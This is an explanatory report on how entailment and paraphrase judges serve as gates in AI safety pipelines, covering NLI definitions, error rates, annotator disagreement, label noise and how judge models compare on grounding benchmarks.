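# The reliability of entailment and paraphrase judges as gatekeepers in safety pipelines

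## What entailment and paraphrase judges do in a safety pipeline

An entailment judge is a model that decides whether one text follows from another, and a paraphrase judge is a model that decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Developers use these judges when a model writes more than people can read and a wrong sentence would do harm. For example, when a company's chatbot drafts an answer to a customer, an entailment judge compares the draft with the company's documents. The customer sees the draft if the documents support it, and otherwise gets a refusal or a human agent.

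The generator is the model that writes the draft. Most judges return a number, so someone has to choose a threshold and set a rule for whether text on each side of it is released, blocked or sent to a person. The judge, the threshold and this rule together form the gate. The same judge can be used in a strict gate or a lax one, so an error rate means little without the threshold at which it was measured.

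### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Both decisions build on natural language inference (NLI). The judge receives a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, and it labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained these labels to some 2,500 online workers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails that there are animals outdoors, because anyone who accepts the caption should accept that too. It is neutral on whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, which might be true of the same photo. It contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, which cannot be true of running dogs. The workers wrote sentences like these for a corpus of 570,152 pairs, which developers later used to train judges.

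Most gates block an answer whether the judge labels it neutral or a contradiction. An answer that adds a plausible detail missing from its source is neutral, but the gate has to stop it as it would an answer that denies what the source states.

Whether two texts contradict each other also depends on whether we assume they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if there was one sinking and are neutral if there were two. The researchers avoided this problem by tying both sentences in a pair to a single photographed scene. A gate has no shared scene to rely on, so if it retrieves a report about the wrong incident, the judge may find a conflict or support that does not exist.

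Most judges inherit a fairly relaxed convention for how certain the hypothesis has to be, given the premise. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set it out for a research contest on recognising textual entailment, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They defined a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary knowledge of language and the world. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* later worded the test as whether a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

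One of the 2005 examples shows how much uncertainty "most likely" allows. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994, but the organisers labelled the pair true because the context makes 1993 very probable. They were stricter about completeness, and labelled a pair false if any part of the hypothesis lacked support.

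A premise logically entails a hypothesis only when the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) collects cases where this standard differs from the inferences typical readers draw. From "most of the passengers survived", readers infer that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. They also infer that Algerians in Paris are Algerians in France, which requires geography as well as logic. Conversely, a self-contradictory text logically entails every sentence, and a set of axioms logically entails even its least obvious theorems, but typical readers would not draw these inferences.

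Korman and colleagues propose revising the PASCAL definition so that entailment depends on what a reader would be justified in inferring, whether or not readers in fact infer it. They also show that this kind of entailment is nonmonotonic, meaning that extra information can cancel it. For example, the report of the crash supports the inference that some passengers died, but adding "nobody was killed" cancels that inference. A judge used as a gate may therefore correctly accept a claim based on three paragraphs of a document, even though the fourth paragraph overturns it.

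### Paraphrase

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines two texts as paraphrases if each logically entails the other when combined with the knowledge that all speakers share. "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo", given the shared knowledge that whatever someone paints is that person's work. The reverse entailment fails because a person's work need not be a painting; it could be a symphony. Similarly, a shortened sentence usually follows from the original but does not entail it. "Mother Catherine will attend" follows from a longer sentence saying that she will attend the hearing on Friday, but the short version does not mention the hearing or the day.

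In practice, people accept paraphrases whose meanings differ slightly. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis note that "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" is accepted as a paraphrase of "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge", although only the second sentence entails that the bridge is finished.

An entailment judge can therefore serve as a paraphrase judge if the gate runs it twice, with the texts swapped the second time, and requires both verdicts to be positive. This makes the gate stricter, but it also blocks more true paraphrases. If the judge wrongly blocks 7% of good pairs in each direction, the gate will wrongly block up to 14% of true paraphrases.

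### How a judge reaches a verdict

A trained NLI classifier processes both texts together. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes this design, called a cross-encoder, in which the software joins the two texts with a separator, the network relates the words of each text to the words of the other, and a last layer classifies the pair. With three labels, that layer produces three raw scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. This pair passes a gate that requires an entailment probability of 80% but fails one that requires 90%.

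Judges built to check sources often have two labels, supported and unsupported. Ramamurthy, Rajeev and colleagues (2024), in *VERITAS*, trained one such classifier partly on NLI data, removing the neutral pairs in the hope of a clearer signal. They then needed another source of unverifiable claims, so they prompted a language model to write them.

To produce a similarity score, the network instead turns each text separately into a list of numbers (an embedding). The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, u and v, which is their dot product u · v divided by the product of their lengths. Texts with related meanings should have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction and so score close to 1, and the gate accepts pairs above a cut-off. The advantage of this method is speed. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the closest pair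 among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours, while embeddings need about five seconds.

Embedding models are faster than cross-encoders but less accurate, especially on unfamiliar material. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on pairs of arguments about a topic absent from the training data and compared the scores with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.60 for the larger cross-encoder and 0.53 for its embedding counterpart. A more basic limit is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the score cannot show which text follows from which. It can serve as a rough paraphrase judge but is unsuitable for judging entailment.

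An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the documentation for an open toolkit that adds safety checks to chatbots, describes a small gate that uses one. The prompt labels the retrieved passages "evidence" and the chatbot's reply "hypothesis", and instructs the model to use only the evidence and answer yes or no. The software converts the judge's answer to a score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses to answer if the score is below 0.5. If a model's reasoning reaches the output limit before it gives a verdict, the software returns 0 and the gate blocks the answer. NVIDIA warns that the check depends on how well the model follows the prompt, and suggests a purpose-built checker for developers whose model follows it poorly.

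### Four uses

Checking an answer against its source is the most common job, and cloud companies sell it as a service. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* requires the supplied facts to "wholly" entail each claim and treats each sentence as one claim, so a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gets the year wrong fails. But the score for a whole answer roughly tracks the share of claims that have support. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a two-sentence answer that wrongly puts Brad Pitt in *Titanic* scores 0.54, so a gate with a cut-off of 0.5 would release it.

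Paraphrase judges also help to test safety classifiers, which label a chatbot's replies safe or unsafe. A tester rewords a reply and checks whether the label changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning*, using an LLM judge to discard rewordings that had altered the meaning.

Other tests need questions with a known logical relation. If one question is the exact negation of another, a forecaster's two probabilities must sum to one. If winning a tournament entails surviving its group stage, surviving the group stage must be at least as likely as winning. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) filtered model-written questions by hand. A judge does this filtering when there are too many questions to read.

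Finally, organisations write their policies in ordinary language, but software enforces formal rules. A language model can translate the policies into rules, but as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) stresses, the translation is not guaranteed to be correct and may drop a clause or add a rule that the policy never contained. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, turn each formal rule back into an English sentence and ask an LLM judge whether the original sentence states it. With the policy as premise, the judge can catch a rule that grants too much, but it cannot catch a requirement that the translator left out altogether, because there is no rule to compare with the policy. Such omissions need a separate check.

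### Accepts, rejects and the rates that describe them

A judge makes a false accept when it passes a pair that lacks the required relation, and a false reject when it blocks a pair that has it. Habib and colleagues report enough data to count both kinds of error for their gate, which combines the LLM judge with five simple rule checks and sends whatever it rejects to a human reviewer. They ran the gate on 714 policy sentences and labeled every translation themselves. The translations of 31 sentences contained errors, and the gate flagged 26 of these. It flagged 10.5% of all sentences, or 75.

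| | Translation correct | Translation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 634 (correct accept) | 5 (false accept) |
| Gate rejects | 49 (false reject) | 26 (correct reject) |

Four rates follow from these counts:

| Rate | Calculation | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | false accepts ÷ all wrong items | 5 ÷ 31 = 16% |
| False reject rate | false rejects ÷ all correct items | 49 ÷ 683 = 7% |
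| Base rate | correct items ÷ all items | 683 ÷ 714 = 95.7% |
| Precision of the gate | correct accepts ÷ all accepts | 634 ÷ 639 = 99.2% |

Precision is high despite the false accept rate because the generator was right about 96% of the time before anyone checked it. Even a gate that let every error through would have had a precision of 95.7%. If half of the generator's translations were wrong and the gate kept the same two error rates, precision would fall to about 85%. The 16% false accept rate is also a loose estimate, based on five misses out of 31, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to about a third.

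Whether a false accept or a false reject does more harm depends on the use. When a gate checks answers against sources, a false accept shows users an unsupported claim they have been led to trust, and a false reject withholds a supported answer. Most builders will tolerate a fair number of refusals to avoid unsupported claims, at least in medicine or law.

In a test of a safety classifier, a judge's mistakes distort the measurement but don't directly hurt anyone. If the judge accepts a paraphrase that turns a harmless reply into a harmful one, the classifier is right to change its label, but the tester records a failure. Such mistakes add up quickly under Pinneri and Louizos's measure, which counts a reply as fragile if any of its paraphrases flips the label. If each reply has ten paraphrases and 2% of all paraphrases are bad at random, about 18% of replies have at least one bad paraphrase.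 False rejects also bias the result, probably downwards, because a judge that tends to reject unusual wording removes the paraphrases the classifier is most likely to mislabel.

Forecasting questions carry a similar risk. If the judge wrongly accepts two questions as negations of each other, the test can mark a consistent forecaster as inconsistent, while a false reject only makes the test set smaller.

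With access rules, a false reject wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. In Habib and colleagues' study, a reviewer would reread 49 sound translations to find 26 faulty ones. A false accept can put into effect a permission that the written policy never gave, and the enforcement software will then apply it to every request.

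## Deciding what should pass when human annotators disagree

Someone must decide which pairs should pass before anyone can measure a judge's errors. The builder records that decision in a specification, which annotators use to label test pairs. Where the specification leaves a question open, each annotator decides alone, and their answers differ. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories under three headings: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of the annotators. Clearer guidelines can close the gaps, but they won't remove the other two causes.

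### Writing the specification

The specification has to answer at least six questions.

| Question | Strict answer | Loose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Each text must entail the other | The source must entail the output |
| Certainty | The hypothesis must be true | The hypothesis is most likely true |
| Background knowledge | Word meanings only | Whatever a typical reader knows |
| Lost detail | Nothing may go missing | Details may go if the rest still follows |
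| Tone | Must stay the same | May change |
| Ambiguous sentences | Every reasonable reading must pass | One reasonable reading is enough |

A gate that checks a summary against a report needs to require only that the report entail the summary, and not the reverse, because a summary should be shorter than its source. But one-way entailment permits any omission. If the report says that a drug relieved pain and caused bleeding in some patients, the summary "the drug relieved pain" follows from it and passes. To block such summaries, the builder has to list the kinds of detail a summary must keep, such as side effects and exceptions.

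Tone matters most when the gate filters paraphrases for testing a safety classifier. Rewording an insult as polite criticism may keep the factual content but make the reply harmless. When a chatbot answers refund questions, a change of tone rarely affects whether the policy supports the answer.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) discusses a pair whose label depends on how strict the specification is. The premise describes a woman sitting on a bench and wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Under a strict specification, the label is neutral because she could be listening to a podcast or to nothing, so the gate blocks the pair. Under a loose specification, an annotator may use the knowledge that people wearing headphones are usually listening to music, so the label is entailment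 and the gate releases the pair.

Three of the five original annotators labelled this pair entailment. When Nie and colleagues asked 100 new annotators whether the statement was "definitely correct", which is close to the strict standard, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. If the specification requires a paraphrase, the pair fails in either column, because the hypothesis mentions neither the bench nor the headphones.

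### How much annotators disagree, and why

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement is just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 people rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was given the premise. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If raters differ only through noise, their ratings should form a single bell curve around the true answer. For each pair, the researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture that could use several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten ratings they had held back.

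A single curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them a sizeable second group of raters clustered around a different answer. Mixtures of curves generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as single curves did. In one case, the raters differed over whether swatting something means hitting it with force. Adding more raters would not settle a question like that, because both groups would grow.

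Extra context did not settle such questions either. In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, then two sentences containing those words, then a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Raters largely agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but they split over a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the effort of reading longer texts. Still, the result should worry anyone building a gate, because the premise is often a long document.

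Nie and colleagues studied how majority labels change with more votes by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The pairs came from Bowman and colleagues' corpus of photo captions and from MNLI, a similar corpus with more varied texts. The majority label changed for 25% of the caption pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full test collections. The percentages for the full collections could be higher, because the researchers did not relabel the pairs with better agreement.

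Even 100 votes did not always produce a stable majority. When a separate panel of 100 people labelled 200 pairs from each set, its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the caption pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. The share of votes each label received was more repeatable, and it differed far less between the two panels than between people and any model Nie and colleagues tested. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

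Ambiguous wording causes a good part of this disagreement. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. In 35% of them, more than one label is reasonable because a sentence has more than one meaning. For each meaning, linguists wrote an unambiguous version of the sentence. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. When nine crowdworkers compared it with the claim that John and Anna are not a couple, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the sentence said "married to each other", all nine chose contradiction.

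Across the ambiguous pairs, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the rewriting. Rewriting probably helped more than Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's added context because it removes one particular ambiguity, while an added paragraph gives readers more material from which to draw their own conclusions.

A gate can use this remedy by sending an ambiguous answer back to the generator for a clearer version. If that is impossible, the gate follows the specification's rule on ambiguity. Readers of a released answer cannot ask which meaning the judge checked, so a gate that protects them should require the source to support every reasonable reading. The looser rule suits the translation of sentences into formal logic, where up to 48% of sentences have several legitimate readings, according to audits cited in *FOL-Proof*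 (Clark and Katz, 2026).

Some odd labels are mistakes. To separate these from legitimate variation, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had annotators check their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 of the contested MNLI pairs from Nie and colleagues' collection and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, without names, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reasons for it.

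In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The last two later rejected their own reasons, so their labels counted as errors and only neutral remained. Of the study's 500 pairs, 37.6% had at least one such error. That share would probably be lower in ordinary data, because the study used only pairs on which annotators had already disagreed.

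Agreement rose as mistakes were removed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once annotators had withdrawn their own errors, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Even then, the pairs had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so some of the variation was legitimate.

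In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) applied a statistical model to the same data and found separate effects from item difficulty, each annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing lapses such as those caused by tiredness. Spending the budget on more labels averages out lapses, and spending it on different annotators averages out individual tendencies, but neither corrects a label when the item misleads nearly everyone in the same way.

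### Whether LLM judges can predict disagreement

If a judge could predict how readers would split, a builder could find the contested pairs without buying 100 labels for each, but current models reproduce the split poorly. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1,000 of Nie and colleagues' caption pairs and 1,000 of their MNLI pairs. Each model gave one label per pair. They then compared the proportions of labels across the 32 models with those across the 100 people.

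Li and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate the proportions as accurately as the models. The expected squared error of the proportions from m people is J/m, where J measures how divided people are on average. A panel of models with squared error E therefore does as well as J/E people. On the MNLI pairs, J was about 0.454 and E was 0.197, so the 32 models did as well as 2.3 people. On the caption pairs, they did as well as 3.75. Li and colleagues project that 64 models would add at most about 0.1 of a person, because the models tend to err in the same direction and their errors do not cancel out.

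In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a model to predict how annotators would split. They either sampled the model's answer ten times or asked it directly what share of annotators would choose a label. The direct question gave better predictions in more than nine out of ten comparisons. They also found that models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer did worse than ordinary chat models on the most divisive items. Their data covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, so the findings may not carry over to entailment.

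Models seem better at flagging contentious texts than at predicting how people will divide over them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human coders. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about legal questions on which the three human annotators agreed less. A builder can therefore run several models over a test set and buy extra human labels for the items on which the models disagree.

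Asking a model outright whether a sentence is ambiguous is riskier. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B recognised at most 21% of the 62 ambiguous items in a sample from AmbiEnt. The sample was small and both models are now much weaker than the best current models, so a builder should repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

### Voting disagreement away or keeping it

The main argument for treating disagreement as noise is that a gate must either release a text or hold it back. A majority vote gives each test pair one label, so the builder can count false accepts and false rejects. Most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs had a single cluster of answers, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators withdrew many of their unusual labels. A more precise specification reduces disagreement further. If it forbids guesses about what people do with headphones, an annotator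 who chooses entailment for the woman on the bench has made a mistake.

Researchers had this argument when the PASCAL contest began. Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that the contest's definition of entailment should specify how much world knowledge counts, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount. Manning replied in 2006 that untrained annotators should find the task natural, because the aim was to model the inferences people make in practice. Most later datasets followed Manning. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) takes his view further. It treats variation as inherent to understanding language and argues that developers need to know why readers differ.

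The best reason to keep the disagreement when testing a gate is that annotators stand in for the people who will read the output. Suppose a source written in March says a wedding is "next December", and a chatbot answers that the wedding is next year. Liu and colleagues showed a similar pair to nine crowdworkers, and three chose entailment, two neutral and four contradiction. If the test set keeps only the most common label, it records a contradiction and loses how close the vote was. If two of the people who chose contradiction had chosen entailment instead, the correct decision according to the test set would have been to release the answer, although four of the nine people would still not have accepted it.

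A builder who keeps the proportions can still reach a single verdict, by deciding that a pair should pass only if, for example, 90% of annotators accept it. A majority vote sets that threshold at half, however much harm a false accept would do. For one of Nie and colleagues' pairs, 100 annotators judged whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety", and they split evenly between entailment and neutral. A majority vote cannot label that pair, but it fails under the 90% rule.

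How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators differ over what the specification allows, the builder should clarify the rule and have them label the pair again. If they understand the rule but still differ over what the text means, customers will probably differ too, so the test set should record the disagreement.

### What wrong labels do to a measured score

Developers often test judges on public benchmarks, which also contain wrong labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four LLM judges on 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. They then read for themselves the 344 items where a judge contradicted the label but its reasoning passed three further LLM checks. The label was wrong in 117 of these items, 159 were ambiguous, and the judge was wrong in only 68.

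The wrong and ambiguous items make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data and did not read every item. Items were often ambiguous because the document gave incomplete information, such as a surname where the statement had a full name. Others had vague wording, required outside knowledge, or depended on whether rounding a number was acceptable.

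Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Supported items rose from 872 to 897, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous items, and unsupported items fell from 869 to 693. Under the original labels, a judge that correctly accepted the mislabelled items would have appeared to make false accepts. After the cleaning, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a 100-point score that weights both labels equally.

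A short calculation shows how a few wrong labels can move a score this far. Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time, and 8% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's errors. With only two possible labels, the judge matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.9032

If a judge is 98% accurate but 8% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is about 90.3%, so it appears to make nearly five times as many errors as it does. Even a perfect judge would score only 92%. In general, if a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, the measured accuracy is m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. A builder who has estimated e by rechecking a sample of labels can recover the true accuracy with a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e), which gives 98% here.

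Label errors can distort a judge's measured false accept rate far more than its measured accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items should pass, the judge is right 98% of the time on both good and bad items, and 8% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 72 good items and 92 bad ones are labeled "unsupported". The judge accepts about 71 of those good items and 2 of the bad ones, so its measured false accept rate is 44%, although the true rate is 2%. An auditor should therefore reread every apparent false accept before reporting the rate.

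The formula no longer works when the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as a correct answer. This judge is right 98% of the time, but its measured accuracy rises to 94% if all its errors fall on mislabelled items and falls to 90% if none do. A worse judge that is wrong on exactly the 8% of items with wrong labels would score 100%, higher than this one.

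Shared mistakes are a particular risk when a judge has learned from the same annotators who labelled the test, or when a similar model wrote the test labels. They may also arise because some texts are confusing. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people disagree about, which suggests that wrong verdicts and wrong labels often fall on the same items. Seo and colleagues read only items where at least one of their four judges had contradicted the label, so their method cannot find a wrong label that all four share. An auditor should also reread a random sample of the items where judge and label agree.

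### Labelling a test set

Collecting several labels per item helps most where annotators make mistakes and least where readers are closely divided. If 70% of readers would accept a pair, a single annotator gives the minority answer among readers 30% of the time, compared with 22% for a majority vote of three annotators and 16% for a vote of five. If only 55% would accept it, a vote of five still gives the minority answer 41% of the time.

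To find out which of two judges is better, it may be more useful to label new items than to relabel old ones. Li and colleagues cite a result by Dorner and Hardt that supports this for large enough budgets and under particular assumptions. But one label per item cannot show whether annotators disagree. A reasonable compromise is to collect two labels for every item, and several more where those two differ or where different models give different verdicts.

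Written adjudication can then correct annotators' mistakes and fill gaps in the rules. Each annotator gives a reason for the label, rereads it later alongside the others' reasons, and may withdraw the label. If the dispute is about the rules, the specification's owner makes a ruling and adds it to the document. This takes time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 pairs, a combined total of roughly 20 minutes of paid work per pair. Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per item. On the 344 difficult items, two annotators initially agreed only 52% of the time.

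Discussion can also help when annotators have pictured different situations. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) suggests that workers who shared what they had imagined would reach a consensus. But such a consensus has a drawback for a gate, because customers will read the text without having heard the discussion. Adjudicators should be free to leave a pair unresolved.

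Unresolved pairs belong in a separate "disputed" class. Scoring a judge as right or wrong on them produces odd results. When Seo and colleagues scored models against the original labels on ambiguous items, o1 got 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5, partly because an item could enter this set only if a strong model had contradicted its label. The builder should report both error rates on the clear items and the share of disputed items that the gate releases. Where a false accept could hurt someone, that share should be close to zero. Real inputs will include pairs like the disputed ones, so deleting them would make the gate look better than it is. The builder may want the gate to abstain on such pairs and pass them to a person.

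## Choosing a judge and measuring its errors

A builder with a specification and a labelled test set can start comparing judges. Public benchmarks help to draw up a shortlist. The main public leaderboard for checking claims against sources, LLM-AggreFact, pools 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. Its test portion has 29,320 claims, including sentences from news and meeting summaries, Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers.

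The leaderboard ranks judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A judge that accepts every claim scores 50, however few of the claims are unsupported. The organisers calculate balanced accuracy for each of the 11 datasets and average the results. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) has a similar name, but it measures how faithfully language models keep to a source when they write, so it helps in choosing a generator but not a judge.

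### Similar scores, different errors

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the highest published score on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 was 79.5. Decision models, which several companies released that year, held the top five places and were within one point of each other. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. The leader has 27 billion parameters, and a version a third of that size scores 77.8. Larger models have not always ranked higher. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* records a time when a model with 7 billion parameters led much bigger ones, which the organisers attributed to its training data.

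Hobbs and Hinson's company sells GauntletScore, a checker that combines two decision models with a general language model. It scored 79.51, a statistical tie with the leader (95% interval 78.5 to 80.5). Hobbs and Hinson also ran each of the three models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims and reported both kinds of error.

| Judge | False accept rate | False reject rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
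| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8 |
| General language model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6 |
| All three combined | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0 |

The single models are within two points of each other on balanced accuracy, but the decision models accept about a third of the unsupported claims and the general model accepts a fifth. Some of these apparent errors will be wrong labels, but those are unlikely to explain the gap between judges because all of them were tested on the same claims.

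Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found the same pattern with two models that they name. They gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to Jev, a decision model, and to GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, with a short prompt and instructions to return only a verdict. Scored the leaderboard's way, the two were 0.6 points apart, a gap far too small to mean anything with 495 claims. Their reported rates imply these counts:

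| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts, of 198 unsupported claims | 46 (23.2%) | 28 (14.1%) |
| False rejects, of 297 supported claims | 54 (18.2%) | 79 (26.6%) |
| Precision | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in false accepts is unlikely to be due to chance. Jev accepted 22 unsupported claims that Astra rejected, and Astra accepted 4 that Jev rejected. A builder who chose between these models by leaderboard score would be as likely to get a gate that passes almost one in four unsupported claims as one that passes one in seven.

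A decision model returns a probability, so a builder can adjust its threshold. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, which covered 35% of the claims, the false accept rate fell to 2.1%, but the other 65% still needed a verdict from another source. OpenAI's interface gives no probabilities for Astra, so Astra's false accept rate is hard to adjust except by rewriting the prompt. Where both candidates return scores, the fair way to compare them is to set their thresholds so that both wrongly reject the same share of good items, then count false accepts.

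### Small classifiers against prompted models

The best recent result for small classifiers comes from SciHal 2025, a contest run by the publisher Elsevier. Entrants labeled claims from an AI research assistant as supported by the cited abstracts, contradicted by them or unverifiable. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) won by fine-tuning three small NLI classifiers on the contest's data and combining their labels by majority vote (*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*).

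The contest used F1, the harmonic mean of a label's precision and its recall, which is the share of items truly in that class that the judge finds. F1 is high only if both are high. The winning trio scored 0.60 on the public half of the test data. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored 0.49 when prompted, and GPT-4o scored 0.43 even with a majority vote over ten answers. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025), which describes a separate entry, also reports that a fine-tuned NLI classifier beat prompting.

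The contest was a harder test for prompted models than ordinary use as a gate would be. The organisers compared an expert's label for each claim with an LLM-based detector's verdict, then drew the test claims only from cases where the two disagreed (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*). The test therefore leaves out most of the claims that are easy for such a model. Two experts independently labelled the disputed claims and agreed on only 55% of them.

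Schopf and colleagues also found near-identical claims with different labels. When a claim included information missing from the abstracts, annotators sometimes marked it as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable. A classifier trained on their labels can learn such habits, while a prompted model follows the written definitions. Confusing the two classes lowered the contest score, but it wouldn't change the decisions of most gates, which block both. Training a classifier on reviewers' decisions may still be a good choice when the reviewers have consistent habits that are hard to write down.

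On tests with less unusual selection, either a fine-tuned or a prompted judge can score higher. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers with human labels, the Mistral model scored 0.67 and Claude 0.62. On TRIVIA+, the researchers' own benchmark, which has much longer sources, Claude scored 0.69 and the Mistral model 0.66. Both models are now old, so the direction of their errors is more informative than their ranking.

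On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned model missed 30% of the answers with unsupported content and Claude missed 14%. The published precision and accuracy imply that the fine-tuned model wrongly flagged about 9% of the good answers and Claude about 21%. The fine-tuned model had the better F1 but about twice the false accept rate, so a builder in medicine or law would probably prefer Claude.

A classifier's earlier training matters as well as its size. *SIRIN* (2026) measured AUROC, the percent chance that a judge scores a random bad item as worse than a random good one, where 50 is guessing. When judging whether a passage could answer a question, a small classifier with earlier NLI training scored 91.3, the same as a prompted GPT-5.4-mini, and a general-purpose classifier scored 50.0. On RAGTruth, the small classifiers scored 80 to 82 for question answering but only 62 to 63 for summaries, so a good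 result on one kind of text is weak evidence of a good result on another.

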